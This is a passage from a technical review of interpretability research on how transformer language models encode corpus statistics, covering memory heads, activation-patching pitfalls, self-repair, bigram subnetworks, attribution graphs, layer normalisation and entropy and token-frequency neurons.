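The team also multiplied the vector at the last token of the subject by the unembedding matrix and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. In the upper layers, nearly half were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man" they included "Marvel", "suit" and "Stark". These tokens resemble a list of words that co-occur with the subject, though nobody checked whether the more frequent ones scored higher.

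### A memorised capital against one in the prompt

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, did relate recall to corpus counts. They used 62,992 prompts like the one about Poland and London, each pairing one of 248 countries with another country's capital. For each prompt, they recorded whether the model gave the memorised capital or the one in the prompt. They also counted how many documents in the Pile mention each country, each city, and each country together with its capital.

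Pythia and GPT-2 models gave the memorised answer more often when the country was common in the Pile. They were also less likely to repeat the city in the prompt when that city was common, so they were more likely to repeat Palikir than Beijing, possibly because a well-known city already has a strong association with its own country. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave the memorised answer more often, first for common countries and then for rarer ones.

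Each count predicted the outcome. But countries that appear often tend to have capitals that appear often too, so the experiment can't show which count matters.

Yu and colleagues then looked for the responsible attention heads without using patching. They multiplied each head's output by the unembedding vectors for the two cities to see which city it favoured, then rescaled the head's value vectors. Rescaling changes what the head writes through its output-value pathway but not where it attends.

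One of Pythia-1.4B's 384 heads, head 7 in layer 15, had a striking effect. Multiplying its value vectors by −0.7 changed the results on the full set of prompts as follows:

| Answer | Original model | Head 15.7 multiplied by −0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| City in the prompt | 26% | 86.2% |
| Memorised capital | 43% | 4% |

The influence of frequency also disappeared, but this is only weak evidence that the head carries it. With a negative factor, the head suppresses whatever it used to promote. And when the model gives the memorised answer only 4% of the time, the rate can't differ much between common and rare countries.

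The head is also more specialised than Yu and colleagues' name for it, "memory head", suggests. Its output-value weights mostly promote geographical words. On the more varied facts in CounterFact, the same rescaling made both the memorised answer and the one in the prompt less common. Strengthening recall was harder than suppressing it, and the best adjustment raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to about 50%.

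### What later work found

*Memory vs. Context?* repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models, using general word frequencies instead of corpus counts. The effect of country frequency appeared in 17 of them but was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The paper suggests that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, or that the general word frequencies may not match those in their training data.

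Another, simpler possibility is that the models gave the memorised capital too rarely for frequency to have much influence. With the question format that Yu and colleagues used, Qwen3-14B gave it in 0.0% of prompts and Qwen3-32B in 2.1%. When the prompt instead continued with "Of course, the capital of", both models gave it about 95% of the time.

A subject's popularity still affects whether some newer models follow a source that contradicts what they learned in training. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using Wikipedia page views to estimate training frequency. When a model answered first and was then given a contradicting source, its odds of following the source fell by 31–40% for each 2.7-fold increase in page views. When the source came first, four of the five models followed it almost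 regardless of popularity. Three of these models have closed weights, so outside researchers can't patch them to find out why.

The evidence for dedicated memory heads is weaker. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) divided influential heads into "memory heads" and "context heads", but *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) removed such heads from Gemma-2B and found that some reversed their role from one kind of prompt to another. Removing head 3 in layer 9 raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 when a single sentence contradicted the stored fact, but lowered it by 0.17 when a coherent paragraph did. Two of the four most influential heads behaved this way.

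A head can also favour the memorised answer without storing the association, so patching it could change which answer the model gives. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) examined heads that suppress a false answer stated in the prompt, and found that they also suppress a true answer stated there. These heads seem to oppose copying in general, so amplifying them would make a model look as if it remembered more.

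### Co-occurrence inside the prompt

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) also uses the word "co-occurrence", but it is a patching study of a different subject, namely which properties of a written rationale help a model answer a question. One model writes the rationale, and the experimenters insert it, intact or scrambled, into the prompt of a second model (sometimes the same one). In one set-up on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, accuracy was as follows.

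| Rationale in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| All words shuffled | 66.3% |
| Shuffled in blocks of three words | 75.9% |
| Sentences shuffled | 79.2% |
| Intact | 79.7% |

Shuffling the rationale in blocks of three words recovered most of what was lost by shuffling it word by word. To find where in the model this happens, Wang and Wei ran the model on the word-shuffled version and, one layer at a time, replaced the vectors at every position of the rationale with those from the three-word-block version. Patching in layers 4–12 recovered most of the difference between the two versions in how strongly the model favoured the right answer. Patching later layers recovered much less.

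High recovery in early layers is partly built into this test, because replacing every rationale vector before the first layer would replace one text with the other and recover everything. The drop in later layers is more informative, because it suggests that the model has by then already copied the relevant information to later positions. Wang and Wei also patched the first, second and third words of the blocks separately. Patching the second or third words recovered substantially more than patching the first. Those words have an intact neighbour to their left, which suggests that the model combines adjacent words early on.

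The study covers words that appear together in the prompt, and it includes no counts from the training corpus. Three-word blocks might help because those sequences were common in training and the model's weights respond to them. They might equally help because local word order conveys meaning that a shuffled list lacks, even in combinations that never appeared in training. Comparing blocks that are common in the corpus with equally informative rare ones could distinguish these explanations. A shared topic is not enough, since Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit.

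### Results depend on the metric and the corruption

Zhang and Nanda repeated the causal-tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, swapping one subject for another instead of adding noise. The peak in the middle feed-forward layers was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects. Noise creates inputs unlike those in the training data, and Zhang and Nanda found signs that it disrupts attention as well as removing information.

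The results also depend on the metric. With swapped subjects, the last token of the subject was 4.33 times as important as its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as important when measured by logit difference. This difference comes from softmax, because adding 2 to a logit can change a probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Measuring probability can also miss components that reduce support for the right answer. If that answer has a probability of 0.03 in the contrasting run, no patch can lower it by more than 0.03.

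Patching several layers together can also inflate their apparent importance. When Zhang and Nanda restored groups of adjacent feed-forward layers, as Meng and colleagues had done, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone.

Different forms of patching can also give conflicting results. Choe and colleagues found that restoring early attention outputs recovered much of the right answer's probability in Qwen and DeepSeek models. But when they restored the vector at the subject, holding those same attention outputs at their corrupted values barely reduced that probability. They concluded that the second intervention was too weak to suppress attention. Another possible explanation is that other components can supply the same information.

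### Components that compensate

Redundancy makes removal experiments hard to interpret. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when experimenters remove one attention layer during factual recall, another often compensates (self-repair). According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the replacement made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2.0 to the logit for "Paris" might lower the logit by only 0.6.

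Some of this compensation involves no backup component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where no later head or feed-forward layer could respond to its removal. The logit still partly recovered, because removing the head changed the factor by which layer normalisation rescales the residual stream.

Compensation also means that the effects of removing individual components don't add up. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much removing each one helped Gemma-2B give the memorised answer despite a coherent false paragraph. The probability of that answer was 0.03 in the original model, 0.12 with the top head removed, 0.24 with three removed and only 0.14 with ten removed. If backup components respond more strongly to common facts than to rare ones, removing a component could even make it look less important for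 the facts the model has memorised best.

### A matched-pair design

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a fact's frequency in the training data, because prompts about common and rare facts also differ in many other ways. Common facts have more famous subjects, whose names may split into fewer tokens, and the model assigns higher probability to the answers. Patching an activation from a prompt about a common fact into a prompt about a rare one doesn't solve this, because the activation carries the subject's identity along with any trace of its frequency.

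Matched pairs would reduce the problem. With a model whose training corpus is open, such as Pythia or OLMo, an experimenter could look for two companies that have the same owner and appear about equally often in the corpus, but co-occur with that owner at very different rates.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that mention the company | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Documents that mention the owner | 40,000 | 40,000 |
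| Documents that mention both | 2,000 | 50 |
| Tokens in the company's name | 2 | 2 |

The experimenter puts companies A and B into the same sentence, "[company] is owned by", and contrasts each with the same prompt about a third company that has a different owner. They then patch each component in turn and compare its effect for A and B, averaged over many such pairs. A second set of pairs would hold co-occurrence constant and vary how common the company is. A component whose effect differs between companies in the first set but not in the second is a good candidate for carrying the co-occurrence statistic.

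The comparison should use raw logit differences as well as the scaled recovery. Scaling divides by the gap between the clean and contrasting runs, so if that gap is wider for A, scaling could hide the effect being tested. The experimenter also shouldn't match pairs on the model's confidence, because confidence may depend on the count and matching on it could hide the same effect.

Matching can control only for what the experimenter has measured. Company A probably also appears in more documents that state who owns it. Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment has the same weakness. Separating the two influences would require retraining the model on edited text.

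## Which circuits carry corpus statistics, and how complete are the accounts of them?

Activation patching can identify components that affect an answer, but it doesn't explain how they work together. Circuit analysis aims to do that, and it has worked best for short patterns of adjacent or nearly adjacent tokens. For facts, researchers can identify many of the components involved but know much less about which statistic each one carries.

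### Three-token patterns in a one-layer model

The model with no layers can store only bigram statistics. Elhage and colleagues next consider a model with one attention layer, no feed-forward layer and no layer normalisation. If $t_j$ is a vector with a one in the slot for the token at position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, the logits at position $i$ are

$$W_UW_E\,t_i+\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}a^h_{ij}\;W_UW^h_OW^h_VW_E\,t_j$$

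The first term is the direct path from embedding to unembedding, and each remaining term is the contribution of one head $h$. Multiplying out the matrices gives two tables per head, each with an entry for every pair of tokens. The output-value table lists how much the logit of a token such as "mind" rises when the head attends to a token such as "keep". The query-key table, $W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_KW_E$, lists how strongly a current token such as "in" attends to "keep".

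Large entries in both tables together form what Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram, a pattern of an earlier token, the current token and the next one. If "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", the head raises the logit of "mind". In another skip-trigram, an earlier "Israel" and the current token "K" raise the logit of "nes", because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. The corresponding corpus statistic is how often "nes" follows "K" in text that has already mentioned Israel, which combines a bigram with a co-occurrence.

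By one measure, 10 of the model's 12 attention heads mainly copy, raising the logit of whatever token they attend to. They tend to attend to a token only from positions where it could plausibly come next, so bigram-like statistics affect copying too.

The tables also contain associations that are not in the corpus, because a head stores a skip-trigram in two parts. The part that determines which next tokens "keep" promotes is the same whether the current token is "in" or "at". The numbers below are invented.

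| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| at | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

A head that promotes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must therefore also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the weights. The direct path and other heads may partly correct them, but the tables would still list "keep … in bay", a phrase that probably almost never appears in the corpus.

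There is also a problem with treating the model as a set of skip-trigrams at all. The more a head attends to one word, the less it can attend to the others. Suppose the training text contains only these four sentences:

| Person | Day | Current word | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Monday | drinks | tea |
| Ann | Friday | drinks | coffee |
| Bob | Monday | drinks | coffee |
| Bob | Friday | drinks | tea |

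No set of skip-trigrams can predict the last word of all four sentences, because each skip-trigram adds a fixed amount for "Ann", "Bob", "Monday" or "Friday". The amounts would have to favour "tea" in two of the sentences and "coffee" in the other two, but both pairs contain the same four words, so their totals are equal.

Two attention heads can solve the problem. At "drinks", the first head attends almost entirely to "Bob" if that word is present, and then it adds nothing. Otherwise it attends to the day and promotes "tea" for Monday and "coffee" for Friday. The second head is blocked by "Ann" in the same way, and otherwise promotes "coffee" for Monday and "tea" for Friday. The tables contain an entry linking "Monday" to "tea", but its effect depends on which other words are in the text. To tell which entries matter in practice, we therefore need to know which words tend to appear together,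 as well as the weights.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that attention depends on all the earlier tokens. Each output-value table is as large as a full bigram table, and they compare their understanding of the model to knowing how to query a large database. They don't claim to understand the model in the ordinary sense.

### Bigram subnetworks

Researchers can search a model with many layers for a small set of weights that reproduces a known statistic, although nobody can read such a model from tables like these. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, did this for bigrams in Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to about a billion parameters. They kept the trained weights unchanged and learned a mask that sets most of them to zero. They trained the mask to make the model's predictions match bigram probabilities, with a penalty for keeping more weights. The mask never removed embedding,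 unembedding or normalisation weights.

The match was measured as the correlation between a network's surprisal and a bigram model's. Surprisal is the negative log probability of the token that actually came next. The full Pythia-1B had a correlation of 0.632. The best subnetwork reached 0.987, and one with only 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings reached 0.959. In every model the correlation levelled off once the subnetwork had roughly 10 million weights, so the bigram subnetwork takes up a smaller share of a larger model.

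The first feed-forward layer held the largest share of these weights. At the end of Pythia-1B's training, feed-forward layers held 82.1% of them, the output-value matrices of attention held 11.6%, and the query-key matrices held 6.3%. The low query-key share makes sense because a bigram prediction doesn't require looking at earlier tokens.

Chang and Bergen also found that the first layer, in both the full models and the subnetworks, rotated the residual stream vectors sharply away from the current token's embedding and towards the vectors from which the model predicts the next token. Random subnetworks of the same size did this much less.

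This location differs from the one in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where trimming the last feed-forward layer of Pythia-1B made "the" much less likely after "in". The results don't conflict, because a subnetwork can be sufficient for bigram predictions without being the only place where the full model stores them.

When Chang and Bergen removed the bigram subnetwork from a full model, the model produced incoherent text that repeated a single common token. The loss rose about as much as when they removed a slightly larger subnetwork chosen to imitate the full model as closely as possible. Removing the same number of random weights had almost no effect. In Pythia-1B, 38% of the weights in the bigram subnetwork were also in the larger one, 15.3 times the overlap expected by chance.

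This shows that the weights are important, but not that the model lost bigram statistics specifically. If later layers all rely on the first layer's conversion from current token to next token, breaking that conversion would ruin every kind of prediction. A more specific test would check whether predictions that depend on bigrams worsen more than those that depend on longer context.

The search can also create some of what it finds, since it found bigram subnetworks even in models with random weights, again concentrated in the first feed-forward layer. These subnetworks matched bigram predictions less well than those in trained models, but the match could be high when Chang and Bergen inserted trained embeddings and unembeddings. The location may therefore partly reflect where such a search succeeds most easily, and the embeddings may hold much of the bigram statistic. The search also used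 general English web text rather than each model's own training corpus.

The subnetworks were still present long after the full model's predictions had moved away from bigram frequencies. In Pythia-1B, they matched those frequencies best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model did. The statistic then became harder to extract, and the estimated correlation for a subnetwork of 500,000 weights fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at step 143,000. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model had begun to use some of the same weights for subtler predictions.

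### A German trigram circuit

Some statistics hold in only part of the corpus, such as the text in one language. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studies how Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, predicts German text from the European Parliament. One feed-forward neuron is active on German text and mostly inactive on English. It directly raises the logits of common German tokens, which amounts to a unigram statistic for German. It also affects neurons in later layers that recognise the start of a common German trigram (a sequence of three tokens) and promote its last token only when the German neuron is active.

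To separate these two effects, the team fixed the German neuron at its average value on English text. In one version, they held all later components at their original values, so that only the neuron's direct effect on the logits changed. In another, they let the later components respond but kept the direct effect unchanged. For 189 German trigrams, the loss rose mainly because the later components changed. The team had selected these trigrams because the neuron mattered for them, so we can't infer from this result how the model predicts a typical trigram.

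More surprisingly, the model learned both to detect German and to complete the trigrams around checkpoint 10, before the two abilities were connected. Disabling the neuron at that stage hardly affected trigram completion. Over the rest of training, the model gradually came to depend on the neuron for this task, until disabling it more than doubled the loss on the trigrams. Meanwhile, the model's accuracy on them barely improved.

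It isn't clear why the model would connect the two abilities if doing so didn't improve its predictions. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the connection stops other text from activating the trigram neurons by mistake. The circuit that carries the statistic at the end of training differs from the one that first learned it, so an experimenter who examined only the final model could easily assume that it had learned these trigrams as specifically German from the start.

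They also found 229 neurons that could distinguish German from English fairly accurately at some point in training. Many soon lost this ability, and most had no noticeable effect on the loss when disabled.

### The parts that recall facts

Factual recall involves more components, and their roles change more. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tracked these components through the training of OLMo-7B, using 160 facts such as Canada's capital and the director of *The Godfather*. It compared 40 checkpoints from the first 200,000 steps with the final model, saved after about 650,000 steps.

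For each token in a test sentence, they worked backwards from the prediction and kept only the connections whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They then classified the model's 1,024 attention heads by how widely the model used them. A general head contributed to more than 10% of tokens on average. A relation-specific head passed that bar only for the answers to one kind of question, such as capitals, and a fact-specific head only for the answer to a single question. (Another category, for heads that mainly process the names in a sentence, remained rare.)

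| Role | Heads early in training | Heads late in training | Chance of keeping the role until the next checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 | 95% |
| Relation-specific | 8 | 78 | 72% |
| Fact-specific | 11 | 99 | 48% |
| Inactive | 911 | 601 | 96% |

Of the active heads, general heads were the most stable and fact-specific heads the least. About half of the fact-specific heads changed role within 5,000 steps. The fact-specific heads in the last of the 40 checkpoints had an overlap of only 0.2 with those in the final model, where 1 would mean identical sets. More than two-thirds of the model's training took place between the two, which makes the low overlap less surprising.

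Some of the instability may come from the measurement. Whether a head counts as fact-specific depends on the few tokens of a single answer, so a head near the threshold could enter and leave the category even if its contribution changes little. A general head's score is an average over every sentence, so it is less sensitive to such fluctuations.

The feed-forward layers were more stable, and most stayed general. When accuracy passed 80%, many temporarily became relation-specific. Hakimi and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because they classified each feed-forward layer as a single unit and used a stricter threshold of 90%. A layer with thousands of neurons can contribute to every prediction even if it stores each fact in a different small group of neurons.

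OLMo-7B learned facts about places sooner than facts about people. It first answered 80% of the place questions correctly at step 25,000, and 80% of the people questions at step 70,000. Hakimi and colleagues think this is probably because the training data contains many more prominent people than prominent places, which makes it harder to pick the right person.

These roles describe how widely the model uses a component, not which statistic the component carries. Comparing common and rare facts would be more informative. It could show, for example, whether the model answers questions about frequent pairs using relation-specific heads and needs fact-specific heads for rare ones, or the reverse.

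### What a frequency shortcut would look like in an attribution graph

Whole heads and layers are coarse units for this question. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced attribution graphs, which use smaller units, in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* later applied the approach to a mechanism that researchers already knew.

The method begins by training transcoders. A transcoder is a network that imitates the output of feed-forward layers, but computes it from a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. They then run the model on one prompt and record the active features, plus an error term for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. They hold the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values from that run, which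 makes the path from one feature to the next linear. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is then

$$a_s\;e_t^\top M\,d_s$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s$ is the vector it writes to the residual stream, $e_t$ is the vector with which $t$ reads from the stream, and $M$ combines all the routes between them, including those through the fixed attention heads. For a contribution to a logit, the token's unembedding vector takes the place of $e_t$. After calculating all the contributions, the researchers remove the small ones and draw the rest as a graph. They can test the graph by suppressing a feature in the original model and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

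GPT-J completes "Bell Labs is owned by" incorrectly. If a frequency shortcut causes this error, a graph for the prompt might include the following contributions. The features and numbers are invented.

| Source | Added to "Google" | Added to "Nokia" |
|---|---|---|
| Feature for Bell Labs | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Feature for technology companies | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Feature for the owner of Bell Labs | 0.0 | 1.4 |
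| Error terms | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Total | 4.5 | 3.8 |

In this example the model has stored the right answer, and the feature for the owner of Bell Labs promotes it. But two features unrelated to ownership promote "Google" more strongly. If we changed the prompt to "Bell Labs is close to", the owner feature should become inactive and the other two should stay active.

The graph could also help show which count explains the output. If the support for "Google" comes mostly from the Bell Labs feature, co-occurrence is the more likely explanation. If it comes from a feature that is active for any technology company, the model may simply be more likely to output a famous name.

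Even a clear graph would cover only the later steps of the trace. It doesn't show how often names occur together in the corpus, so the researcher would have to build graphs for many pairs of names and check whether the direct contribution grows with each pair's frequency. The error terms are a particular concern for rare pairs, because training favors reproducing the most common activations, and the transcoder may not learn a separate feature for an association that matters for only a few prompts.

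### How much of the behaviour a circuit explains

Researchers usually judge a circuit by corrupting everything outside it and checking whether the model still does the task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance while using no more than 5% of the model's connections. They tested four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task, which Chen and colleagues also used, was to complete a sentence about John and Mary with the right name.

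A circuit can pass this test and still leave out a lot. For example, if two heads can each supply the right name, a circuit with only one of them could pass. Tigges and colleagues say there is no definitive way to check for completeness. The best-known test compares the circuit with the full model while removing many different combinations of parts. Few researchers use it because it is complicated and takes a lot of computation.

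The 80% also refers only to the chosen measure of performance. For the sentence about John and Mary, that measure is the difference between the logits of the two names. If we used the same measure for "Google" and "Nokia", a component that raised both logits equally would not change the difference and could be missing from the circuit. A general preference for well-known companies, one of the frequency effects we would want to find, could raise both logits equally.

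There is little evidence on whether different search methods find the same circuits. Tigges and colleagues scored connections with a gradient-based approximation because more accurate patching methods would have been too slow for so many checkpoints. Hakimi and colleagues also found that patching took too much compute, and they did not compare methods. Their method can't check the Pythia results because it doesn't support models like Pythia, whose attention and feed-forward layers work in parallel.

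### Do circuits last?

Tigges and colleagues found that individual heads can lose their function late in training while the model's performance stays the same. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying the right name to the output after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another head specialised in continuing sequences, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this ability near the end of training, just as a head in a later layer became better at it.

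The overall method for choosing the right name was more stable. Tigges and colleagues identified three steps in the final model and measured how much each contributed at earlier checkpoints. Once the circuit had formed, the heads that carry out the last step, promoting the right name and suppressing the wrong one, always accounted for more than 70% of the relevant effect. Most of the other scores were above 50%. Models with up to 2.8 billion parameters used much the same steps, but their circuits tended to contain more components.

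This suggests that findings from a small model may apply to a larger one, but the team checked the steps for only one task. In that task the model reads the answer from the prompt, so the circuit carries out a general skill rather than recalling a stored association. Tigges and colleagues also caution that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. The turnover among fact-specific heads in OLMo-7B suggests that a fact can't be reliably tied to a particular head, such as head 7 in layer 15, even within one training run.

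### Is a full account still the goal?

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has tested how large a network it can fully understand. In *AlgZoo* (2026), Jacob Hilton describes tiny networks, not language models, that the group trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and did not succeed. By comparison, the bigram subnetworks contain about 10 million parameters. Chang and Bergen have a good description of what such a subnetwork predicts and a rough idea of how it does so.

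Two leading teams have moved away from seeking full accounts of models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models down into understandable parts and describe how they interact, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proven difficult and that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

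Besides difficulty, Lindsey points to another reason for Anthropic's change, the urgent need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and to monitor reasoning that the models don't write down. The team still plans to look for the causes of unwanted behaviour and to study how models generalise. Some of that work could involve tracing behaviour back to training, even without a complete description of the network.

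In the 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argues for continuing detailed analysis. Many of a network's own neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and Cammarata argues that the field gave up on studying them too early for that reason. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and found that roughly 90% of neurons had one main function and only 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

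Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on the thresholds chosen. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

The two percentages differ so much partly because they measure different things. A researcher can label a neuron correctly without knowing how it combines with thousands of others to produce a logit. Good labels alone would still help trace statistics, because an experimenter could look for an association in the model's own neurons, as Quirke and colleagues did, without first training a transcoder.

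Such a search might find neurons like one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron for the *Titanic* that was also active on text that seemed unrelated. In many of those cases the next word was "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. The neuron may reflect how often the ship and the word "boat" occur together in the training data, but testing that would require finding a similar neuron in a model with an open corpus and counting how often the two occur together there.

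## What does layer normalisation do to a frequency signal?

Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream by factors that depend on everything earlier layers have added to it. A neuron can therefore change a prediction by changing these factors, without promoting or suppressing any particular word. Methods that treat the factors as fixed, such as attribution graphs, miss this effect.

### Why the division gets in the way

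For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, layer normalisation computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta,\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_i x_i,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i(x_i-\mu)^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the entries, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are learned vectors that stay the same for every input, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.

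Researchers can fold most of layer normalisation into the next weight matrix. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are linear, so they can be multiplied into that matrix once without changing the output. The bias becomes a constant added to the result. But the division by $\sigma$ can't be folded in, because $\sigma$ changes with the input. Doubling $x$ also doubles $\sigma$ and leaves the normalised vector unchanged (ignoring $\epsilon$), whereas a fixed matrix would double its output.

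Normalisation erases the vector's overall length but keeps the relative sizes of the contributions that make it up. The model divides the whole sum by one number, so a contribution ten times as large as another stays ten times as large. This could matter for a frequency signal, because in Im and colleagues' theory, which has no normalisation, the size of a word's contribution partly reflects its frequency.

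Suppose the stream has only four entries. After normalisation, the first two are the logits of two candidate tokens, and the output ignores the other two. We leave out $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and let a neuron add (0, 0, 2, −2) to the stream.

| | Stream | $\sigma$ | Normalised stream | Probability of the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | (2, −2, 0, 0) | 1.41 | (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) | 0.94 |
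| With the neuron | (2, −2, 2, −2) | 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.88 |

The neuron writes only to entries that the output ignores, yet the favourite's probability falls from 0.94 to 0.88.

### Entropy neurons

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that some neurons in the last feed-forward layer act this way. These are called entropy neurons because they mainly affect the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens. The team looked for neurons with large output weights that nonetheless shift every logit by almost the same amount, since a uniform shift doesn't change the softmax output. In GPT-2 Small, such neurons write almost entirely to about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions, and the unembedding matrix maps those dozen to nearly zero.

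To test whether the neurons work through normalisation, the team replaced each one's activation with its average over a sample of web text, in two versions. In one, they let $\sigma$ change and measured the neuron's total effect on the loss. In the other, they held the final $\sigma$ at its original value, which left only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total, in some cases only a small fraction of it.

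One of these neurons makes GPT-2 Small less confident when text repeats. The team gave the model 100 tokens, then repeated them. When they capped the neuron's activation during the repeat at its average from the first half, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. Disabling an induction head considerably reduced the neuron's activation. An induction head can therefore both promote the token it copies and activate a neuron that lowers the model's confidence.

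Such neurons might also influence whether a model gives a memorised answer or one from the prompt. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts that state a falsehood, such as that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, and then repeat the sentence up to the last word. When they disabled 12 entropy neurons in the model Phi-1.5, 0.4% of its memorised answers switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Among answers that had matched neither source, 2.5% switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. These effects are small, though larger than those of random neurons, and Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons play a significant role in the choice.

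The changed answers are also somewhat puzzling, because dividing every logit by the same number can't change which one is highest. Either the neurons also affect some logits directly, or the rescaling changes the size of the logits relative to something that normalisation doesn't rescale, possibly the bias $\beta$.

### Unigram frequencies in the bias

The model adds $\beta$ after the division, so $\beta$ changes each token's logit by an amount that doesn't depend on the prompt. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that in GPT-2 these amounts largely follow unigram frequency. They averaged each model's predictions over many positions and compared the result with the unigram distribution of OpenWebText, which they used as GPT-2's training corpus. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between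 the two, which is zero when they are identical.

| Model | With $\beta$ | Without $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Without $\beta$, the small model gave common words too little probability and rare words too much. The two largest models hardly depended on it, so they must represent most of the same information elsewhere.

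Kobayashi and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Small further on abstracts of machine-learning papers. The rank correlation between the boost each token gets from $\beta$ and its frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while the correlation with its frequency in the original corpus fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.73. This change in the bias after training on new text is evidence that token frequencies in the training text influence the weights.

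The formula implies that $\beta$ and entropy neurons can interact. In the four-entry example, suppose the second candidate is a common word and $\beta$ adds 2.5 to its logit. Without the neuron, the logits are 1.41 for the first candidate and 1.09 for the common word. With the neuron, they are 1 and 1.5, so the common word becomes the top prediction. An entropy neuron could therefore move a prediction towards unigram frequencies even though its weights contain no frequency information.

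### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that change the influence of unigram frequency more directly. For Pythia-410M, they took the logarithm of each token's frequency in the Pile and subtracted the average log frequency over the vocabulary. The result is a vector $v$ with one entry per token. Adding a positive multiple of $v$ to the logits raises them for common tokens and lowers them for rare ones.

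As before, the team fixed a neuron at its average activation and measured the change in loss. They then repeated the measurement after undoing the part of the change that lay along $v$. If $l$ stands for the original logits and $l'$ for the logits after ablation, the corrected logits are

$$\tilde l=l'+\frac{l\cdot v-l'\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

If a neuron's effect on the loss shrinks a lot after this correction, the neuron was acting largely through unigram frequency. The team called such neurons token frequency neurons and examined five of them closely. Ablating them also changed the distance between the model's output and the unigram distribution about as much as ablating some of the entropy neurons did.

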